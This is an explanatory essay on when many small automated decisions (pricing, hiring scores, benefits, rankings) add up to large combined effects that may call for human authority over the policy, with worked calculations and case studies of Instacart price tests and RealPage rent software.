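# Small automated decisions with large combined effects, and when they call for human authority

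## What a consequence threshold is and what it can miss

Companies and public bodies leave many routine decisions to software, such as setting a shop's prices, ranking posts on a social network and removing some of them, or sorting benefits claims. The usual safeguard is to let the software settle small matters and to keep a person in charge of large ones. A consequence threshold marks the boundary between the two, the level of effect above which an organisation may not leave a decision to an automated system alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main data protection law, contains such a threshold. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes the article as an in-principle ban on fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects.

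A threshold of this sort applies to the effect of a single decision on the person it concerns. A system can make two billion decisions in a year that each fall below the threshold but together take a hundred million dollars from its users. Whether that is a concern depends largely on how one counts the losses.

### Why not check everything?

The case for a threshold is that human attention is limited. Some of the clearest evidence comes from programming assistants, which can run commands on a user's computer and often ask permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's own assistant, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so there may have been little to refuse. But Anthropic also paid professional testers to work through coding sessions in which one request was for a plainly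 dangerous command. The testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the exact levels may not carry over to other settings. Still, one would expect roughly this decline in anyone answering so many similar requests.

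Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, make the general point that supervision in high-volume settings can become mostly a formality, because the person formally in charge may lack the time, information or incentive to contest the machine's proposals.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a budget for human review of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps). The budget is the maximum load that one reviewer can sustain over a given period. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or get more reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people decide on high-impact and irreversible ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, similarly places human decisions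 at set points because people cannot approve an agent's every action. These points depend on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of what the agent is about to do.

This advice makes sensible use of a reviewer's time, but it judges each action separately, so a minor, reversible action is left to the machine no matter how often the machine repeats it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that too many review requests make reviews worse, but its design lets the program that coordinates the agents call for a person when it detects a pattern, such as accumulating cost, even if no single step would have warranted a review.

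### A retailer and five cents

Suppose a retailer's system sets prices for 10 million customers who each make 200 purchases a year, for a total of 2 billion pricing decisions. If the system adds five cents to each purchase and nobody buys less as a result, each customer pays 10 dollars more over the year, and the retailer collects an extra 100 million dollars.

Having people check these decisions would make no sense. At ten seconds each, the work would take about 5.6 million hours a year, or more than 3,000 full-time jobs. If a reviewer costs $18 an hour, each check costs five cents, so the retailer would spend as much on checking as the customers lose. The reviewers would also find nothing, because even the most attentive person would approve a carton of milk priced at $2.05 instead of $2.00, and would be right to by any standard that applies to one carton. The testers in Anthropic's study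 missed things they could have caught, but more attention would not help here because there is nothing to catch in any single price.

The retailer's *policy* is the rule, model and settings its system uses to make all its pricing decisions. The *aggregate effect* of that policy is the combined effect of all those decisions over a stated period, here 100 million dollars over a year. What a threshold catches depends on which quantity one compares with it, and there are three main ways to choose that quantity.

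*Per-decision accounting* compares each decision's effect on the person it concerns with the threshold. Each of the retailer's 2 billion decisions has an effect of five cents, far below any level at which a regulator would plausibly demand a human decision. Adding up all the effects on one customer over a year would raise the figure to 10 dollars, which is still too low. The total reaches 100 million dollars only when the effects are also added across all 10 million customers, and a rule that considers one person at a time leaves out that sum.

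*Per-system accounting* classifies a whole system by its use and expected effects, and attaches duties to the system, such as testing or record-keeping. The retailer gets a single entry, "retail pricing", and owes duties only if that use is on the list of uses that carry them. If it is, no one has to show that a customer was seriously injured, which is an advantage over the first method. But the entry may well be the same at one cent as at fifty. Because the class depends on the system's use and the effects people expected in advance, a later change in the settings can multiply the total effect without changing the class.

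*Per-population accounting* measures the combined effect of one or more systems on a population, whatever the size of each decision. It is the only one of the three methods that is sure to count the 100 million dollars, but it is also the most demanding. Someone has to choose the population and the period, and estimate what customers would have paid without the five cents. The situation without the policy is the *baseline* with which its effects are compared, and people may disagree about it. The retailer may reply, perhaps truthfully, that its costs rose and that it would have raised prices anyway. We also can't tell from the total whether anyone did wrong, since the 100 million dollars might have paid for higher wages in the warehouse.

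Totals also hide harm to individuals. If the same system charged one customer 5,000 dollars by mistake, the annual figure would barely change, while per-decision accounting would flag the charge at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same weakness in oversight where a person supervises a whole system instead of its individual outputs. This approach scales well but detects individual harm late. The paper's remedy is to layer the methods according to the stakes, with a person deciding any single case that exceeds a set value. A count of the total should therefore supplement the ordinary threshold rather than replace it.

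### Losses that nobody contests

Harm to society is different from a large total of harms to individuals. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes three kinds of harm by whose interest is wrongfully set back. Her example is a biased facial recognition system. When it leads to discrimination against a particular person of colour, that person suffers *individual harm*. *Collective harm* is the sum of these harms to the people of colour whom the system discriminates against. *Societal harm* is the damage to everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including the interest of people whose faces the system never scanned. Smuha similarly argues that profiling that aims to manipulate voters affects more people than the voters it manipulates, because they all have to live with the election result.

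On these definitions, the retailer's 100 million dollars is collective harm, a sum of individual losses, if it is harm at all (a price rise is not obviously wrongful). Societal harm would require something further, such as shoppers everywhere, including those who never buy from this retailer, no longer trusting that posted prices mean what they appear to mean. Anyone measuring effects on a population therefore cannot calculate societal harm by adding up individual losses, because it may be serious when the sum is modest or absent when the sum is huge.

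Smuha also explains why the people affected so often fail to stop a practice themselves, even when the law gives them a right to object. They may not know about the practice, or may be unable to prove that it caused their loss, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. They may have consented to it in return for some personal gain, which also weakens the position of third parties who want to object on their behalf. She calls this the egocentrism problem. Or they may know about the harm and mind it, but think it too small to be worth challenging, which she calls the *threshold problem*. A customer who discovers the five cents could recover 10 dollars a year, but most people value the afternoon they would spend writing to the retailer at more than that. The other 9,999,999 customers have the same reason not to complain. The retailer therefore receives few complaints, and its head office can't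 easily tell whether customers are satisfied or have decided that complaining isn't worth the effort.

"Threshold" has two meanings here. Smuha's threshold is the point at which objecting becomes worth the trouble for the person harmed. A consequence threshold is the point at which a rule requires the organisation to involve a human being. A harm can be small enough to fall below both. The retailer has no duty to look at the five cents, and the customer has no good reason to, so complaints can't be relied on to reveal what the rule lets through.

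Smuha adds that societal harm typically comes from a widespread or constantly repeated practice rather than a single occurrence, and that it tends to become apparent late. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that each automated decision in government may meet every condition of accountability even though the accumulated pattern meets none.

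### Many choosers, or one

Economists described this pattern long before such decisions were automated. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) tells the story of a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way into town in all seasons and weathers. People travelled by car, bus or air when they could and took the train only when they couldn't. The railway did not earn enough to continue, and it closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of the people who had been travelling by other means.

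The economist Alfred Kahn (1966) named this kind of outcome in *The tyranny of small decisions*. Travellers chose trip by trip, and no single trip could have saved or doomed the service, but the railway had to make one large, long-term decision based on the total of those choices. Kahn's general point, which Futility Closet quotes, is that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a large outcome X that equals 100x, it does not follow that those hundred people would have voted for X if asked. He proposed asking each resident how much they would have pledged per year to keep the trains running, and comparing the answer with what they actually spent on tickets. This test makes the year, rather than the single trip, the unit of choice.

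Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the idea to ecology. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. Nobody planned this, and Odum thought the public would probably have voted to preserve the marshes. Owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts one after another, and no higher authority considered whether the region should keep its marshes.

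The retailer's small decisions add up in the same way, but a single policy determines all 2 billion of them. Ithaca's travellers and the people who drained the marshes decided separately, for their own reasons. At the retailer, somebody chose the five cents, or chose the goal that led the software to it. The company can calculate the total from its own sales records and can reverse the policy with one change of settings. Odum complained that nobody ever put the central question to the people at the top. At the retailer, that question would simply be whether to take another 100 million dollars from customers this year.

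This concentration is why the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, treats such systems as a form of power. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend and that informs bail decisions in the United States. Previously, no individual could influence such decisions across many jurisdictions without changing the law. Now the head of the company that owns the program can do it by telling the engineers to prefer one understanding of fairness to another. Each bail decision is serious in itself, but Lazar argues that such systems are also a form of power where each decision is minor. Whether a platform promotes or demotes one person's post may matter little even to that person, while the platform's choices about promotion in general can decisively affect public debate.

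The contrast with Kahn is weaker if fifty retailers run fifty different systems and each adds a cent or two. No one policy then accounts for the total, and the case becomes more like Ithaca. Smuha calls this the problem of many hands, in which software components, employees and whole organisations all contribute to a result and it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. But where a single policy does account for the total, it makes sense for its owner to answer for it.

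Two questions remain, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is how to count the effects, including which people to cover, for how long, and against what baseline. The second is what a large count should require. Someone could accept the figure of 100 million dollars and hold that the retailer need only publish it. Someone else might want a *trigger*, a measured level of aggregate effect at which a stated human duty or power begins. They might attach to it *human authority over the policy*, meaning the power of an accountable person or body to approve, change, suspend or end the policy. Judging a policy is a different job from reviewing single cases, and there is slight evidence that people may be better at it. The Claude Code users who approved 97% of single requests rejected 39% of the plans that the assistant put to them, according to Anthropic. A software plan is very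 different from a national pricing policy, but it lets a person judge many steps together before the machine takes any of them.

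## How small effects add up

The retailer's 100 million dollars came from multiplying the number of decisions by the effect of each. Multiplying works when every decision adds the same sort of thing to the total and no decision changes the effect of the others. But small effects can also combine into a total much larger or smaller than this product, or the total can stay the same but fall on a few people. Five patterns cover most cases, and each requires a different calculation.

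### Gains and losses that cancel

If a policy makes N decisions with an average effect of m, its total effect is N × m. Suppose a city's software recalculates housing benefit for a million households every month, and a new version pays 900,000 of them one dollar more and the other 100,000 nine dollars less. The average effect is zero, so the total is zero however long the policy runs. But each household in the smaller group loses 108 dollars a year, and the group as a whole loses 10.8 million dollars. If the software cuts payments to, say, everyone with irregular earnings, mostly the same households will lose money every month.

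The remedy is to calculate a separate total for each group, but the result also depends on which decisions one combines. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used software from one vendor, pymetrics. The software scores applicants on how they play online games and recommends some of them to the employer. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a group's selection rate calls for scrutiny if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

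The researchers then calculated the ratio for each position. About 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of the applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone through. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, whose overall recommendation rates for men and women could still look equal.

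Multiplying the effect of one decision by the number of decisions gives the wrong total when each effect depends on how many other decisions the policy makes. A navigation app can save one driver five minutes by suggesting a side street, but if it sends ten thousand drivers down the same street, none of them saves any time.

### Rare but serious errors

A system that makes N decisions with an error rate of p will make N × p errors on average. With 5 million decisions a day and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 5,000 errors a day, or about 1.8 million a year. If each error costs someone 200 dollars, the average cost is 20 cents per decision. Unlike the retailer's five cents, this loss falls entirely on about one person in a thousand, who loses the full 200 dollars.

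A loss of 200 dollars may well exceed a consequence threshold. But nobody can tell in advance which decisions are wrong, so a rule based on each decision's expected effect will let every decision through.

The formula requires an error rate that holds in actual use, and rates this low are hard to measure. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of finding no errors. Finding none is also compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 15,000 errors a day.

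Errors may also share a cause. If they occur independently, the daily count will rarely differ from 5,000 by more than 150. But if they all come from an occasional faulty update, the system could run for 99 days without a mistake and then make 500,000 on the hundredth. The average would still be 5,000 a day, but an office that can correct only 5,000 errors a day would be overwhelmed that day.

### Repeated errors, and who gets them

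If a person faces k independent decisions, each with a chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When each decision is 99.9% reliable (p = 0.001), a person who faces 1,000 of them in a year, or nearly three a day, has about a 63% chance of at least one error that year.

This formula fails when the errors are not independent. Suppose a million people each face 1,000 decisions, so that an error rate of 0.1% produces a million errors. If the errors fall at random, about 632,000 people suffer at least one, and only about 19,000 suffer four or more. If the system instead fails every time for the same 1,000 people, perhaps because their names contain a character it can't process, the error rate and the total are the same, but those people suffer 1,000 errors each and the other 999,000 suffer none.

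*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes measuring this concentration by dividing the observed share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the systems failed independently. The pymetrics data allow a rough version of the calculation. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions for each position had been independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four. The actual share was 10%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, which is also well above what independence predicts. However, only 522 people applied to that many, so the 4% is about 20 people.

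This happens partly because the software reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and models that weigh the same results in similar ways produce similar decisions. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues analyzed the data and found that rejections were only about as concentrated as they would be if the decisions were independent.

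Using different vendors may not solve the problem. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026, *Monocultural Biases*) gave ten language models from ten providers a job vacancy and two invented candidates, and had each model choose one for an interview. They tested each model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The share of candidates rejected by all the models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. The share after post-training ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups, mainly because the post-trained models chose older candidates less often. But these models were also better at picking candidates whose skills and experience matched the job, which probably explains some of their agreement.

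Some cases are also harder than others. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that commercial systems were more likely to all fail on an image when human labellers disagreed about it, though they sometimes all failed on clear images too.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that a shared ranking need not shut anyone out. If ten firms with one vacancy each rank the same ten candidates identically and hire in turn, each firm takes the best candidate left, and all ten candidates get jobs. This is a good reply where firms hire that way, but it doesn't apply to people who are rejected for scoring below a fixed pass mark. Bommasani and colleagues treat the pymetrics scores as having such a mark.

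### A small shift in a whole population

Suppose scores on a test follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread) of 15. People who score below 70, about 2.3% of the population, qualify for special help. If something lowers everyone's score by 0.3 points, or 0.02 standard deviations, nobody will notice the difference in themselves or anyone else. But in a population of 100 million, about 110,000 more people will score below 70.

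If N people have normally distributed values, and each value moves a distance d towards a cut-off that lies c from the average, the number who cross it is N × [Φ(d − c) − Φ(−c)]. Here c and d are in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. With N = 100 million, c = 2 and d = 0.02, this is 100 million × (0.02385 − 0.02275), or about 110,000 people.

This figure is easy to overinterpret. Each of the 110,000 people lost the same 0.3 points as everyone else, and all of them started just above 70. Crossing 70 matters only if something really changes there, such as whether a person can live without help. If the cut-off is just a convenience for statisticians, a better summary is that everyone lost 0.3 points.

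In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained why such shifts are easy to miss. He distinguished why one person gets a disease and another doesn't from why the disease is more common in one population than in another. Blood pressure varied about as much among Kenyan nomads as among London civil servants, but the whole London distribution was higher. The reasons some civil servants had higher blood pressure than their colleagues might be largely genetic, and a researcher could know them exactly without knowing why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads.

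Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies that compare individuals would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking would no longer distinguish the sick from the healthy. Anyone who studies a policy that applies to everybody has the same problem. Comparing one user of a platform with another can't reveal the effect of a setting they all share. Researchers need to compare them with people who live under a different setting, or with records from before the change.

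Rose also showed that most cases of a condition can come from people at low risk. In data he cited, mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 in 1,000 of having a child with Down's syndrome, compared with more than 13 in 1,000 for mothers aged 40 or over. But the younger mothers had 78% of all births, so they had about half of the children with the syndrome, while mothers aged 40 or over had 13% of those children. A safeguard that covers only high-risk decisions can similarly miss most errors.

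The side effects of a policy meant to help can add up in the same way. A measure can bring large benefits to a population but offer little to each person in it, which Rose called the prevention paradox. A small risk can then outweigh the small benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although only about 1 in 1,000 people a year had fatal complications.

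The calculation for the test scores assumes that everyone's score moves by the same amount. The same fall in the average can have very different results depending on who loses points and how many they lose. If a random 1% of people each lose 30 points and nobody else is affected, the average still falls by 0.3 points, but about 477,000 more people end up below 70. If the top 1% each lose 30 points instead, nobody new falls below 70.

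Whether real populations move as a whole is therefore an empirical question. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, describe data that Rose and his colleagues took from 52 centres in 32 countries, where the average level of a risk factor was strongly correlated with the share of people with extreme values. For alcohol, according to *Public mental health from an international perspective*, a difference of just 15 ml a week in average consumption was associated with a considerable difference in problem drinking. But heavy drinkers raise the average themselves, so some correlation would appear even if moderate drinkers had no influence on them.

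Penman and Johnson doubt that shifting the whole population is the best way to prevent obesity, because the distribution of body mass has changed in shape as well as position. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* adds that concentrating on a high-risk group can be more efficient when most cases do come from it.

### Feedback and tipping points

With feedback, part of each effect outlasts the decision that caused it and influences what happens next. If a fraction a of the total carries over from one round to the next, and each round adds a new effect e, the total tends towards e/(1 − a).

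Suppose a ranking system gives a video one extra view a day, and every ten extra views today bring nine more tomorrow because the system promotes videos that people watch. The video will eventually get 10 extra views a day. If 99% of the extra views carry over instead of 90%, it will get 100. Someone who measured only the first day would find one extra view in either case. Even a modest error in estimating the carryover rate can be serious, since going from 90% to 95% doubles the total.

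The formula fails if a changes over time or reaches 1. When a is exactly 1, everything carries over and the total grows by e every round without limit. When a is above 1, the growth accelerates until something else stops it, such as when a video runs out of potential viewers.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tell a fictional story about such a loop. Employers use an algorithm to screen out applicants who seem likely to be arrested. The people they reject are more often unemployed, and some steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and reports of these arrests lead the algorithm to rate unemployed people as even more likely to be arrested. The story shows how a prediction can help bring about the outcome it predicts, though it isn't evidence that this happens. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023),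 in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, mention the related risk that a system trained to predict what users like may shift their interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

Effects accumulate slowly when a is close to 1. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. Nobody can perceive the amount in a single meal, but small amounts can build up and cause mental health problems. Diners can't protect themselves from lead they can't detect, and the United States handles the problem by regulating food.

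In other cases, nothing happens until the total reaches a limit. Suppose a clinic needs 1,000 patients to stay open and has 1,200, and a referral system starts sending patients elsewhere, so that the clinic has five fewer each month. For 40 months the clinic treats everyone who comes, but in the 41st it has 995 patients and closes. All of them then have to go elsewhere, like the last passengers on the Ithaca railway. A study of the first three years would have correctly found that the referral system had no effect on access to care during that time. In such cases an average effect per decision is no use, and one has to know where the limit is and how close the total is to it.

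Large effects can also arise when several systems interact. Critch and Russell recount that in the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies triggered one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

### When small effects fail to add up

Psychologists have argued for several years about when repetition makes a small effect important. They often measure effects by a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they go together perfectly. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argued that an r of 0.05, though very small for explaining a single event, can have real consequences in the "not-very long run".

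Funder and Ozer's main example, taken from the psychologist Robert Abelson, is baseball. A batter's skill has a correlation of only about 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat, but a player bats about 550 times in a season. Over that many turns, someone who gets a hit 30% of the time will have 165 hits and someone who gets one 20% of the time will have 110, a difference worth millions of dollars in salary. Funder and Ozer suggest that friendliness may work the same way, since a student who has 20 conversations a day will reach 550 in less than a month.

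Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) argued in *Small Effects* that complex psychological phenomena have many causes, each likely to have only a small effect, and that journals that demand large effects encourage researchers to produce inflated ones. They also argued that some small effects matter because they accumulate over time and across large numbers of people.

In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023) replied that researchers had started to use this argument as a general excuse. By early 2022, 48 papers had cited Götz and his co-authors. Of these, 31 did so to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered reasons the effect might not matter. Anvari and colleagues want anyone who claims that an effect will grow to name the mechanism and explain why opposing mechanisms won't cancel it.

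Habituation is one of these opposing mechanisms. If people respond to each repetition 90% as strongly as to the one before, a thousand repetitions add up to only ten times the first effect. (This is the feedback formula again, here giving a ceiling on the total.) People may also return to a set point, as their happiness often does after a change in circumstances, or push back, for instance by correcting someone who has the wrong idea about them. These mechanisms don't reduce a baseball player's hit total, because early hits count as much as later ones.

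Funder and Ozer had acknowledged most of this. But they pointed out that consequences can accumulate even when the effect itself fades. A person who comes home from work irritable may recover by morning every day, but two years of slightly more frequent quarrels could still damage their marriage. So the two sides disagree mainly about who has to provide the evidence. The critics seem to be right about that, since anyone can multiply a small number by a large one and get a result that is completely wrong.

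Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, add that a small correlation does not always mean a small effect on each person. A bulletproof vest makes a large difference to people who get shot, but its effect would look tiny in a study of the whole population because hardly anyone gets shot. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, reports that among British civil servants, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, since most smokers die of something else. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. Before multiplying a small average effect, one should therefore find out whether it reflects small effects on everyone or large effects on a few.

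In *Effect sizes and what to make of them*, Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2024) have since proposed either setting effect-size benchmarks to suit the context or dropping benchmarks altogether.

### From a trial to everyone

Companies often test a new setting on a small share of their users and then multiply the result. This assumes that what happens to one person doesn't depend on how the company treats anyone else. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that this assumption usually fails on online platforms, whose purpose is for people to interact. If a company shows more of some content to a test group, its members may share it with people in the comparison group. The two groups then become more alike, and the trial can underestimate the effect.

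A trial can also overestimate the effect. If a few students receive help with tuition fees, more of them go to college, and graduates' wages hardly change. If the government helps everyone, there will be many more graduates, and the extra pay that a degree brings may fall, so fewer people want one. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) cites an analysis in which ignoring this response would make the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten. The effect can also reverse. A measure that helps a few fishermen catch more may lead to overfishing when every fisherman adopts it, and then they all catch less.

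A company can improve its trials by assigning whole clusters of users to the new setting, choosing clusters with few outside links so that less of the effect leaks into the comparison group. According to *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (2025), a large experiment on a network can also serve as many overlapping local ones, allowing researchers to estimate some of the direct and indirect effects. But predicting what happens when everyone gets the new setting usually requires further assumptions about how people and markets respond.

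Even when decisions don't interact, multiplying a result multiplies its uncertainty. Suppose a trial finds that a new setting costs users one cent per decision, with a margin of error of two cents. Over a billion decisions, the estimated loss is 10 million dollars, but the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of 30 million to a gain of 10 million. Making the margin ten times smaller takes a trial a hundred times as large. Funder and Ozer estimate that a psychology study needs about 1,500 people just to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero.

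A larger trial reduces random error but not bias. Primbs and colleagues point out that nearly all psychological variables correlate with each other in big enough data sets, and that in some fields this background correlation may be as high as 0.10, twice the 0.05 that Funder and Ozer consider potentially consequential. A company with a billion records could measure an r of 0.05 very precisely and still not know whether its own policy caused any of it. Randomly assigning people to the old and new settings removes most of this problem, if the company keeps some people on the old setting long enough to see whether the effect lasts.

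## Small price differences charged many times

Sellers set enormous numbers of prices and record what each customer paid. The aggregate effect of pricing software is the price difference it causes multiplied by the number of purchases, as with the retailer's five cents. The main difficulty is establishing the baseline, because nobody observes what customers would have paid without the software.

### How software sets a price

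Vendors of pricing software publish few details, but Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, infer how it usually works from promotional material. The software trains on past sales, costs, market conditions and prices, including competitors' prices. It sets the prices it predicts will maximise profit, adds the resulting sales to its data and repeats the process. Many programs use reinforcement learning, so they repeat a strategy more often if it has worked well before. According to the vendors, a large majority of customers let the software run without human intervention.

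The software's choice of price depends heavily on its estimate of demand. Suppose the retailer pays $1.50 for a carton of milk and sells 1,000 cartons a day at $2.00, for a profit of $500. If the software estimates that a price of $2.05 would reduce sales by 2%, the expected profit is 980 × $0.55, or $539, so it raises the price. The increase would reduce profit only if sales fell by more than about 9%. To check its estimate, the software can charge $2.05 to some customers and $2.00 to others for a week. If sales hold up, $2.05 becomes the normal price and the next test starts from that price.

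People still choose the objective, such as profit, total sales or clearing old stock, and they can limit how far a price may move. But if the objective is profit, no step in the cycle requires anyone to work out what customers lose in a year.

Small price differences can add up to a large total in at least three ways. A single company can charge some customers more than others, either as a test or because of what it knows about them. Prices can rise across a market when many sellers rely on the same software. Separate pricing programs may also learn to avoid undercutting competitors because doing so is unprofitable.

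### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, a grocery delivery company, handled nearly 300 million orders in the United States in 2024. In 2022, it bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments for retailers. Instacart told retailers in its marketing material that shoppers don't know they are in an experiment, and that the price changes each shopper sees are "negligible". It also said that the same small changes across a network of stores would produce data that "changes the game". Instacart claimed that the software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3%.

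Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes an attempt to measure these changes from the outside. Groundwork, an advocacy group, worked with Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organisation. They recruited volunteers through social media, among More Perfect Union's members, and by emailing Consumer Reports members who had joined earlier research projects. In September 2025, the volunteers joined video calls, selected the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their online carts at the same time, and sent in screenshots of the prices without buying anything. One group did this together in a conference room in Washington, D.C. The five tests covered Target and Safeway stores in four cities. Of the 437 people who sent data, 193 sent submissions the researchers could use.

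About 74% of the items had more than one price. At one Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where prices varied, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Some of the differences cancelled out within a basket, and basket totals varied by about 7%.

The researchers turned this 7% into a widely quoted figure of $1,200 a year, using Instacart's estimate that a household of four spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year. The figure compares a household that always gets the highest total with one that always gets the lowest. Most households would be in between. At a Target in Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers saw a total of $84.43 or $84.81, while 13% saw the highest, $90.47. The average shopper there would have paid only about 2% more than the lowest total, or roughly $350 a year on Instacart's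 estimate of spending. The gap was probably larger at a Safeway in Seattle, where 92% of shoppers saw more than the lowest total.

Even these smaller figures use the lowest price as the baseline. If a store normally charges $4.59 for eggs and tries both $3.99 and $4.79, some shoppers gain from the test and others lose, and shoppers as a group could come out ahead. The researchers did not know what the stores would have charged without the tests, and they did not follow anyone over time. If the software often reassigns people to prices at random, a household's gains and losses will largely cancel over a year, but a household that stays in an expensive group will pay more every week.

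Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers at random, without using personal or demographic data, and that most customers saw the standard price. The study's data fit this account. Shoppers' age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart made no statistically meaningful difference to their prices, though a study of 193 people who were not a representative sample could easily miss a modest effect. The study is good evidence that shoppers saw different prices for the same goods, but it doesn't show that Instacart tailored prices to individuals or that the tests raised average grocery prices.

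Instacart also argued that only ten retailers ran such tests, and that the results could help them decide "where to invest in lower prices — for all customers," as quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*. Target, however, said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices, adding a charge for its own costs, and evaluating how large that charge should be.

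The study appeared on 9 December 2025. Over the next two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and Reuters reported that the agency had opened an investigation. On 22 December, Instacart said it was ending all item price tests immediately, but maintained that the tests had never used personal data. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, they can also keep testing discounts and promotions on different shoppers, which can still leave two people paying different amounts for the same eggs.

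### Rents across a market

A landlord who raises the rent alone will lose tenants to the building next door. If the landlord next door raises the rent too, fewer tenants will leave, and both landlords can charge more. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it reduced competition between them in this way.

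Later that year, the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that the software added an average of $70 a month, or 4%, to rents in buildings that used it. The total cost to tenants in 2023 was about $3.8 billion, which implies that some 4.5 million homes were affected. The Council thought that RealPage's software covered nearly a quarter of homes in larger apartment buildings.

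The economists reached this figure in three main steps. They estimated how tenants would respond if all the landlords using the same program raised their rents. They used that estimate and data on actual rents to calculate how far above cost the landlords would set rents if they acted as a group. They then calculated the markup the same landlords would choose if they competed, and took the difference. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) shows that the competitive baseline is a model's prediction, not an observed rent.

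The result of such a calculation can be very sensitive to how readily tenants leave. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. In the simplest textbook model, a seller whose costs are c per unit, and who faces an elasticity of e, makes the most profit by charging c/(1 − 1/e). If coordination lowers the elasticity from 5 to 4.3, the most profitable rent rises by about 4%. If it lowers the elasticity only to 4.6, the rent rises by about 2%, and the total cost to tenants is about half as large. (These elasticities are illustrative and don't come from the Council's data.)

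The Council acknowledged that it had used averages for whole metropolitan areas and several simplifying assumptions, so its figures are rough. It also assumed that landlords were coordinating through the software, citing Wharton School research that had found statistical evidence of this. It called $3.8 billion a lower bound because it had left out tenants in other buildings, whose landlords can profitably charge more when those using the software raise rents. Calling the figure a lower bound is reasonable if the assumption about coordination is right.

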